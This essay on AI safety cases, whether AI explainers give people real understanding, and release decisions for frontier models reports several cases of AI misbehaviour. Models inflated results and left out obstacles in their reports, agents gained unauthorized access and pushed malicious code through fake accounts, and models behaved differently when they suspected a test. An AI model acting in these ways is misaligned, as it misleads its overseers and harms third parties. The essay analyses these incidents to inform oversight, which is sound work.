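A safety case can be hard to check even when its authors are honest. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers digging through hundreds of pages to find the argument, and authors who assume that reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses two real industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for a system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They contain 317 and 506 items, and the larger one has 127,765 possible pairs of items. Most of the pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer has to know enough to tell which ones are related.

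The best evidence on AI safety cases comes from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on a case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The case concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm this way:

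- stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans;
- at least basic awareness of its own situation.

Its tests suggested that the model did not have both.

The reviewers found that the case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. The case covered use inside the company but left unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also challenged the premise that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, both by accident and without any stealth.

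These are good objections, although the second example is weaker than the first because Knight Capital lost about $460 million, below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both examples were accidents, so they show that ordinary checks can miss a damaging change, not that a saboteur could easily get one through. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing its argument, but couldn't tell whether the company had relied on it when deciding to deploy the model.

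The review supports the idea that documents help people combine their knowledge. The reviewers included experts in system safety, AI governance and AI testing, who could connect what they knew to particular steps in the argument because Google DeepMind had written those steps down. But they also divided the work. Two of them checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticizing the other's work.

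Nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed, and collections of known flaws can't show this either. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts flaws from six published safety arguments into seven categories, but it uses only articles in which somebody had already reported flaws.

A better test would plant flaws for reviewers to find. *Tampered ML* (2026) adds a realistic mistake to the published design of a machine learning experiment and tests whether AI models detect it. Human reviewers compare the two versions without knowing which has the mistake, then judge whether the mistake was fair. No comparable test of people reviewing safety cases appears to have been published. Such a test should include assumptions that span more than one specialist's work, such as the one about missing readings, and compare reviewers working alone with mixed teams. It should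 also include some sound cases, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted flaw.

### Whether a safety case can replace somebody who understands

A safety case can only store answers, like the card of landing speeds in a cockpit, so it can't replace a person who understands the system or a team that reliably works out its behaviour together. In the triage example, every piece of evidence could be accurate and the main claim still false, and someone would have to connect the facts to discover this.

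A safety case can still help people understand the system, especially those who write or challenge it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers first make their own analysis of how harm could occur, partly because this gives them a deeper understanding, and only then compare it with the developer's. They warn that having a safety case doesn't ensure that the key people understand the risks. A company could check this by asking whoever approves a model to predict, with the document open, what would happen if one of its assumptions were false. If they could only repeat the conclusion, they would have learned little from the safety case.

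The document should make it obvious when nobody understands some part of a system. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for each doubt about a safety case, with spaces for the assumptions behind the doubt and the reviewers' expertise. If no form for the triage model listed a nurse among the reviewers, the hospital would know to ask a nurse next. A rule against deploying a system while a serious hazard is open would give companies a reason to fill such gaps, but also to close hazards carelessly. Somebody independent would therefore have to check the reasons for closing them.

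A gap that has been written down is also harder to excuse afterwards. A manager who approves a safety case in which 40% of the hazards are open has a much worse excuse than the nurse, because the manager could have counted the open hazards in an afternoon, even if understanding the system might have taken months.

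## Whether explanations by AI tools count as human understanding

A manager who would need months to understand a triage model could ask an AI tool to explain it. Suppose the hospital buys an explainer, a language model that has read the triage model's code, its test results and the ward's records, and answers questions about them in plain English. The explainer has all the facts that the designer, the tester and the nurse know separately, so it might work out in a minute that the scores are unreliable on crowded nights. Whether anyone at the hospital then understands the triage model depends on which of three roles the explainer plays:

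- **An instrument that a person reads.** The nurse asks what the model does with a missing reading and learns that it fills in a normal value. The nurse can then see what will happen on a crowded night.
- **A source that a person trusts.** The explainer warns the manager not to rely on the scores on crowded nights. The manager believes this but couldn't say why it is true.
- **A holder of understanding that no person has.** The explainer monitors the ward's records and switches the triage model off when too many readings are missing. Nobody at the hospital knows why the model keeps going off.

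The nurse clearly understands the danger, and would still understand it if the explainer broke down. The manager's position is harder to judge. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that people who don't know the reasons for a claim should at least keep evaluating how reliable its source is, and that they have a duty to do so in their own field. Hila worries that reliable language models will discourage people from trying to understand things for themselves. Hila also thought that such models only pass on information whose basis people have already established. That is out of date, because AI systems have since produced new mathematics. But the worry about discouraging understanding is greater if no person has ever worked out the reasons for a claim.

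The philosopher Paul Humphreys was concerned with something like the third role. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, he thought machine learning might become a new scientific authority, with a way of representing the world that people can't translate into their own terms. Explainers are attempts at such a translation, and so is research that tries to read a model's inner workings directly. The chapter gives a less pessimistic view than Humphreys did, because scientists can still control other parts of a machine learning project even if they can't follow what the model has learned.

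### Whether a tool can be part of someone's mind

Hutchins treated a team and its instruments as one thinking system. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind*, make a similar claim about one person and a notebook. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If the notebook had listed 51st Street, he would have believed that and gone to the wrong place.

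"The Extended Mind" argues that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in someone's head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside. For example, Tetris players can rotate a falling shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, whereas rotating it in their heads takes about 1,000 milliseconds. They often rotate it on the screen to find out whether it will fit.

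Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's relationship with his notebook:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They consider the first three conditions crucial and the fourth debatable. A software engineer who takes every question to an AI tool might meet the first two, but a nurse with 40 patients waiting probably wouldn't consult an explainer before each decision.

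Automatic acceptance causes more trouble, because somebody responsible for patients ought to question an AI tool's explanations. The more carefully the manager checks the explainer, the less the explainer resembles Otto's notebook. A defender could reply that people also trust their own memories until something seems wrong. This reply works if the manager knows enough about the triage model to sense when an explanation is wrong, but then the manager already has some understanding of the model.

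An explainer fails the fourth condition because it composes new answers on request, whereas Otto wrote his own entries. If we drop this condition, it is hard to say why the manager doesn't already believe everything the explainer would say if asked.

An address is also much simpler than an explanation. Otto can find the museum without knowing anything else about New York. But a manager who has been told only that the scores are unreliable on crowded nights may not realize they will also be unreliable on a quiet morning when the blood pressure monitors break down.

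Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why other people couldn't extend someone's mind too, as long as the person trusts and relies on them enough and can easily consult them. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him. By the same reasoning, the commander in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example could understand a weapon through a trusted programmer, which would make their requirement much easier to meet.

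The argument also makes people responsible for more. If the explainer is part of the manager's mind, the manager may have believed the scores were unreliable without ever asking about them. A manager can't count the explainer's information as their own knowledge to show that somebody understood the model, then deny having that knowledge after an accident.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Mathematicians can now be sure that a proof is correct without understanding it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. A reviewer's question then exposed a gap that took about a year to repair, and Wiles published the corrected proof in 1995. At the time, people could become confident in the proof only by working through the argument.

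In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude wrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and that the proof is 13 million lines long. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the mathematical guidance by occasionally suggesting what to do next. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Reading the proof at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

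People can know that the proof is correct without reading it, because Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before. They only need to know which assumptions the proof uses, that the one-line statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and that Lean works. A separate program confirmed that the statement matches the one in Lean's main library of mathematics.

Knowing what the checker relies on can matter a great deal. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let the security company get a few lines of nonsense accepted as a proof of the theorem. When Lean cut a small piece from a text at an impossibly distant position, its logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program gave the whole original. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one, and anything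 follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Anyone who asked Lean to list the fake proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one, which amounted to trusting the compiled program. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Mathematicians had understood Wiles's argument for decades, and Claude followed a simplified version of it. But Lean would have given the same assurance if nobody had ever understood the argument.

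Lean checks the proof but not what anyone says about it. Anthropic also published extracts from Claude's reasoning, and notes that it has not independently verified the mathematical claims in them. In one extract, Claude misremembers a number as 1, notices that a formula doesn't fit, and corrects it to 2. In another, Claude drops its planned approach to a step after another agent points out a false claim. Lean would have rejected any step that depended on such a mistake, but the same mistake could appear in an explanation for people without any program catching it. Anthropic thinks that a computer-checked proof shouldn't replace an explanation that people can follow.

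### Authors who must explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks for evidence that authors understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The organizers want speakers to be able to answer basic questions about their results.

Each paper submitted to STOC 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare their slides, but a human author must give the talk and should be visible. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. STOC's *Call for Papers* says that all listed authors must be human and are responsible for the submission.

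These rules resemble the moderate version of the single-understander requirement. One author must understand the main ideas well enough to explain them, but every author is responsible, including any who couldn't have given the talk.

A video is a fairly weak test, though. An author could rehearse an AI-written script. Reviewers can't interrupt a recording with questions, and they don't have to watch it. Questioning authors live would reveal more but take much longer, since STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

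### Why "correct" is easier to check than "safe"

A hospital might rely on a computer-checked proof that its triage model is safe instead of trying to understand the model. Suppose a program proves that the model marks as urgent every patient whose blood pressure reading is below some dangerous level. This proof would be useful and would hold even on crowded nights, but it wouldn't protect patients whose blood pressure nobody has taken.

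The hospital could ask for a proof about those patients too, but only if somebody had already thought of them. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree about what it means. To define "safe to deploy" precisely, people have to decide which harms matter, how much risk is acceptable and which situations to include. They may disagree about the harms and the acceptable risk, and they may overlook some situations.

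A proof about the triage model would also need assumptions about the ward, such as how often readings go missing and whether nurses have time to question a score. A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from these assumptions, but someone would have to observe the ward to find out whether they are true. Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, they may also stop being true, for example if the hospital gets new monitors or has fewer nurses.

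Checked proofs can still reduce how much people need to understand. If a program has proved that the software follows its specification, the nurse and the manager can concentrate on whether the specification suits the ward. But the crowded-night failure comes from a mismatch between the specification and the ward.

### Whether the explanations are reliable

AI models' accounts of their own work can mislead people without containing an outright lie. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Neither came close to matching a recent method by human researchers, but both reported inflated results.

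Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better by chance. If such a method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning showed that they recognized this. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns.

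Both write-ups also described in detail new methods that did little, while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader could therefore have confirmed every sentence and still come away with the wrong idea, and the researchers had to check each result themselves.

Newer models can also leave out what a reader most needs to know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. If an explainer with this tendency couldn't open the ward's records, it might give the manager a reassuring answer without mentioning that anything was missing, as the triage model does with the nurse.

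In these tests, models reported on their own tasks, and training may have rewarded them for appearing to succeed. An AI tool explaining another company's triage model might give a more candid account. But omissions are especially dangerous when knowledge is divided among people, because the reader often can't tell what the explanation should have included.

An explainer may also share the faults of the system it explains. If both learned from medical records in which readings were rarely missing, the explainer might describe the rule for missing readings as harmless. An explainer from a different company could help, but only if its weaknesses differed from the system's.

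### What people understand after AI help

People can also get correct help from an AI tool without learning much from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before. In a quiz afterwards, those who used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The group with the assistant didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

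Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to do better in the quiz than those who let it write or fix their code. This supports the distinction between an instrument and a trusted source. However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, compared two AI tools in an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students with neither tool, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students with a tutor that gave hints designed by teachers, instead of simply giving answers, did 127% better in practice. The tutor largely avoided the harm in the exam, but its students didn't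 have a similar advantage there.

Both experiments tested people learning something new over a short period. An experienced safety engineer might gain more from an explainer, since they would know what to ask. The results still show that good work done with an AI tool is poor evidence of what the person understands.

Evidence from software companies has a related limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. This suggests that the quality of the code held up, but it doesn't show how well its reviewers understood it. A firm usually reverses a change because somebody has noticed a problem, so the rule for missing readings could stay in the triage model for years if nobody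 noticed a problem with it.

### The case for counting the tool, and who takes the blame

Suppose the explainer is nearly always right, and the manager consults it before every decision about the triage model. When someone asks what would happen if the ward changed its monitors, the manager gives the right answer within a minute and acts on it. The manager makes the same decisions an expert would, and the patients are just as safe.

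People already rely on tools to understand things. An engineer can understand a bridge without being able to calculate every load by hand, so it seems arbitrary to say that a manager who uses an AI explainer doesn't understand a model merely because the explainer does more of the work. If we counted only unaided understanding, we might also have to conclude that nobody can understand some AI systems, even ones that a person with an explainer could run safely.

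However, the engineer knows roughly what the loads should be, and would notice if the computer's figure were ten times too high. A manager who couldn't notice a comparable mistake in an explanation relies on the explainer in a different way. The manager also has to think of the question about monitors, unless the explainer raises it first.

Reliable explanations would prevent much of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent, but wouldn't meet their other aim of having someone to hold responsible. An AI explainer can apologize, but it can't lose its job or pay compensation, and its apology would hardly satisfy a bereaved family. If the explainer understands the model and the manager only knows who will be blamed, they resemble the programmers and the commanders in the weapon example, though people could blame the programmers for keeping quiet.

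A defender of the extended mind could say that the explainer is part of the manager's mind, so one person meets both clauses of the tracing condition. The manager must then take responsibility for the explainer's mistakes. This is fair if the manager could have noticed them. Otherwise the manager becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame in place of the company that supplied the explainer.

### Testing the person who uses the tool

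An employer could settle much of this by testing the person instead of arguing about where the understanding is. The person should be able to predict when the system will fail, notice when an explanation is wrong, and act on what they notice.

An examiner could test prediction by asking about situations the explainer hasn't discussed with the person, such as a night when the monitors stop sending data. The person would answer first without the explainer and then with it.

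The examiner would then alter some of the explainer's answers and mix them with unaltered ones. Some alterations should be false statements, and others should be omissions, which a fact-check can miss.

| What the person can do | Likely role of the explainer |
|---|---|
| Predicts failures without the explainer and notices wrong explanations | An instrument |
| Needs the explainer to predict failures, but notices most wrong explanations | An instrument, though the person depends on it |
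| Needs the explainer to predict failures and accepts wrong explanations | A trusted source |
| Can't predict failures even with explanations, though the explainer prevents them | A holder of understanding that the person lacks |

People who know different parts of the system could take the test together. The designer might notice a false statement about the code, and the nurse might notice one about the ward. If together they reliably caught the mistakes, the explainer would be helping them combine what they knew, even if neither could judge all of its answers alone.

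Acting on a doubt needs a separate test because it takes authority and time as well as knowledge. The hospital could run a drill that simulates a crowded night. In the drill, a patient has a reassuring score but no blood pressure reading, and the explainer wrongly indicates that the missing reading makes no difference. A nurse who understands the danger and is free to act on it will take the patient's blood pressure before sending them to the waiting room.

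## Whether anyone understands frontier AI well enough to release it

A hospital can drill a nurse on a triage model because the model has one job. A company that releases a frontier AI model can't rehearse everything people will do with it. If a responsible release requires somebody who understands the model, perhaps no company should release one at all. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

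1. A company can release an AI model responsibly only if at least one person understands it.
2. Nobody understands a frontier model.
3. Therefore, no company can release a frontier model responsibly.

The conclusion follows only if "understands" means the same thing in both premises, and the single-understander requirement comes in three strengths.

| What one person must understand | Does a responsible release require it? | Is it true that nobody has it? |
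|---|---|---|
| Strong: every part of the model | No, since nobody understands every part of an airliner either | Yes |
| Moderate: the capabilities, limits and effects that matter for the decision | Perhaps, unless a team can do the same work | It depends on who will use the model, and for what |
| Weak: being in a position to understand those things | Plausibly, but this asks for little | Probably not, since for many questions somebody could run another test |

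The argument could therefore succeed only on the moderate version. Even then, the first premise is less convincing for a release than for an attack with an autonomous weapon, because a company can usually spend weeks on the decision and consult many specialists. The premise is more convincing after the release, when staff may have only minutes to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving model.

The second premise depends on what people know about a model's inner workings, its behaviour in tests and its effects in use.

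### Inner workings

By the end of 2026, it was too sweeping to say that nobody understands how large language models work. Anthropic's undated information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* states the second premise this bluntly.

Much of a language model's calculation passes through neurons, small units that each respond to certain patterns in the text and make certain outputs more or less likely. Researchers long believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that a project he began at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since used better tools to study the open model Qwen3-32B. Counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of these responses have one main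 job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and the figures preliminary.

His colleagues tested such descriptions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents describe neurons in another open model. A second model, given only a description, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

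Research at Anthropic points to the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it adds the name "John" to the output in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

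This kind of knowledge can reveal things that ordinary tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods for making a model forget dangerous information about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the information instead of removing it. Somebody who knew only that the model now failed an exam on the subject would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

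But knowing what each neuron does isn't the same as knowing what they do together. Spending ten seconds reading about each of Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million neurons would also take one person more than two years of full-time work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, suggests that the task grows with the model. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each step to predict text almost as well as they do with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

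Nobody outside the leading companies knows how well these results carry over to their unpublished models, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. According to the same post, one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour nobody had seen yet. Describing neurons doesn't achieve that aim by itself.

Two leading interpretability teams have also stopped treating complete understanding as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning.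 Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people learn less by reading what it writes.

### Behaviour in tests

Tests can reveal a lot about a model whose internal workings nobody understands. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) found that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm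 resulted.

Newer models behaved better, but nobody is sure why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If it came from awareness, it may disappear in ordinary use.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested, and they don't always say so. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool trained to translate a model's internal states into English. Before the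 release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped the researchers find cases in which the model believed it was in a test without mentioning this.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if the model would have done the same thing anyway. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure that counts only cases where awareness of a test seems to have shaped a real choice. The figure was 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little about how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

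A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it would in real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. But a model might also behave worse in a test because it mistakes real targets for imaginary ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems. A company therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion by assuming that the model is a little worse than it looks.

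### Effects in use

Finding out what models have already done is difficult too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of those four incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. A person reading one of those every minute for eight hours a day would need more than 50 years. Those at Anthropic who know that the wider search found nothing worse know it mostly because Claude reported it, so they were trusting Claude as a source, not just using it as an instrument.

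These were mainly records of training and testing, which a company can search freely. Effects on customers and strangers are harder to see. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026, and that independent researchers discovered this only months later.

On the moderate version, then, the second premise is true of some releases and false of others. Someone at a developer may well know enough to release a model that only summarizes documents and can't use the internet. But probably nobody can predict well enough what the same model will do when millions of people use it as an agent with few restrictions.

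### Who decides on a release

Companies' own rules set out in some detail who approves a model and which documents staff must prepare. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI reviews a model in stages. During research, it concentrates on containing the model. When staff use the model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour, and when the public uses it, the company adds protection against misuse.

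OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. For the triage model, one such condition would be use in a ward where readings are often missing. Deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold depends partly on "holistic judgment", so somebody has to weigh the evidence as a whole. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it had.

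Anthropic came closest to naming the people who must judge whether to release a model. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received a report on the model's capabilities and made the final decision. The company has since revised the policy and now explains its reasoning in longer documents. The part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models in high-stakes settings is more than 60 pages long and rests on eight main claims.

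One of those claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Anthropic gives four arguments for this, two of which show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" when taken alone. Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new one could both mislead if models behave differently when they suspect a test, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. A reader who checked each argument separately might miss this shared weakness.

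Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that has reached a critical capability level can be released generally only after the appropriate corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate.

All three companies make somebody answerable for approving a model, but receiving a report on a model is not the same as understanding it. A chief executive who has read 60 pages may know which risks the staff consider small without being able to tell whether the staff are right. The companies' rules are more consistent with the view that many people can understand a system between them than with the view that one person must understand all of it, provided the committee or executive actually combines what those people know.

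### What three state laws require

American states have started to regulate decisions about releasing frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they review their risk assessments when deciding on a release. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but they must report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

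| Law | Who has the main duties | In force from | Annual independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which auditors must check | January 2027 | From 2028 |

Unlike the UK's Senior Managers regime, none of the three puts its main duties on a named individual. They also don't require anyone to show that they understand a model. The EU AI Act's rules on competent overseers apply to particular high-risk uses, not to the release of a general-purpose model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI makes one of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for EU rules. Someone still has to decide which of the companies'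 employees need to understand what.

The Illinois audits could help if auditors ask whether the company's evidence supports its decisions. If they only check that the company followed its published framework, they could approve a release that nobody understood.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors have often used medicines without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not show until 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and researchers still disagree about why. Regulators want evidence that a medicine is safe and effective, but they can approve one even if its mechanism is unknown.

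Thalidomide shows both the danger of releasing a drug without understanding how it works and how people can manage that danger. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before companies withdrew it. In 1998 US regulators approved it for a complication of leprosy, under a strict programme of pregnancy tests and contraception. Researchers didn't identify the protein through which it causes the defects until 2010. So doctors could use thalidomide much more safely once they knew whom it harmed, even though they didn't yet know how it caused the harm.

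This is good evidence against the strong version of the requirement. It is weaker evidence against the moderate version, because doctors learn more about medicines from trials than developers learn about AI models from tests. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a certain reaction, and later patients are like them, doctors can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A developer that ran 3,000 tests without a failure could draw the same conclusion about the model's failure rate only if its tasks and behaviour in use were like those in the tests. But a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and people use general-purpose models for tasks that nobody has tested. Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 failures for every million tasks.

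### Four responses and their costs

A company could treat a model like a medicine and require only that somebody understand how it behaves. This takes the least work and is reasonable for uses that closely resemble the tests. But the company may overlook abilities or tendencies that the tests don't reveal, such as the hacking knowledge that models appeared to have lost. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating a model's test results as a lower bound on its abilities.

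Accepting pooled understanding would bring in more kinds of evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The assessors would have a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. They need time and access to confidential information, and somebody has to combine what they find. Pooling also can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Anthropic and AISI both investigated the hacking incident and still disagreed about why newer models did better.

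The company could instead restrict a model to uses that somebody understands. This responds most directly to the moderate version, because it reduces what the person has to know. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. For example, a hospital could first use the triage model in one quiet ward, and need new approval before using it on crowded nights.

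Restrictions block some safe uses, and they also have to work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it, so someone has to understand how those safeguards could fail as well as what the model can do.

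The remaining response is to wait. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. He did not cite a lack of understanding, but improving alignment depends partly on finding out why models misbehave, so understanding may have been an indirect reason. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, a reason that concerns its safeguards more than anyone's understanding of the models.

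Waiting delays a model's benefits, and one company's delay may achieve little if others continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading companies to act together, alongside government measures, to slow development enough for safety to keep pace. Even a long pause would need a way to end, so a company could decide in advance what somebody must be able to predict about a model before its release, and which wrong predictions would extend the pause.
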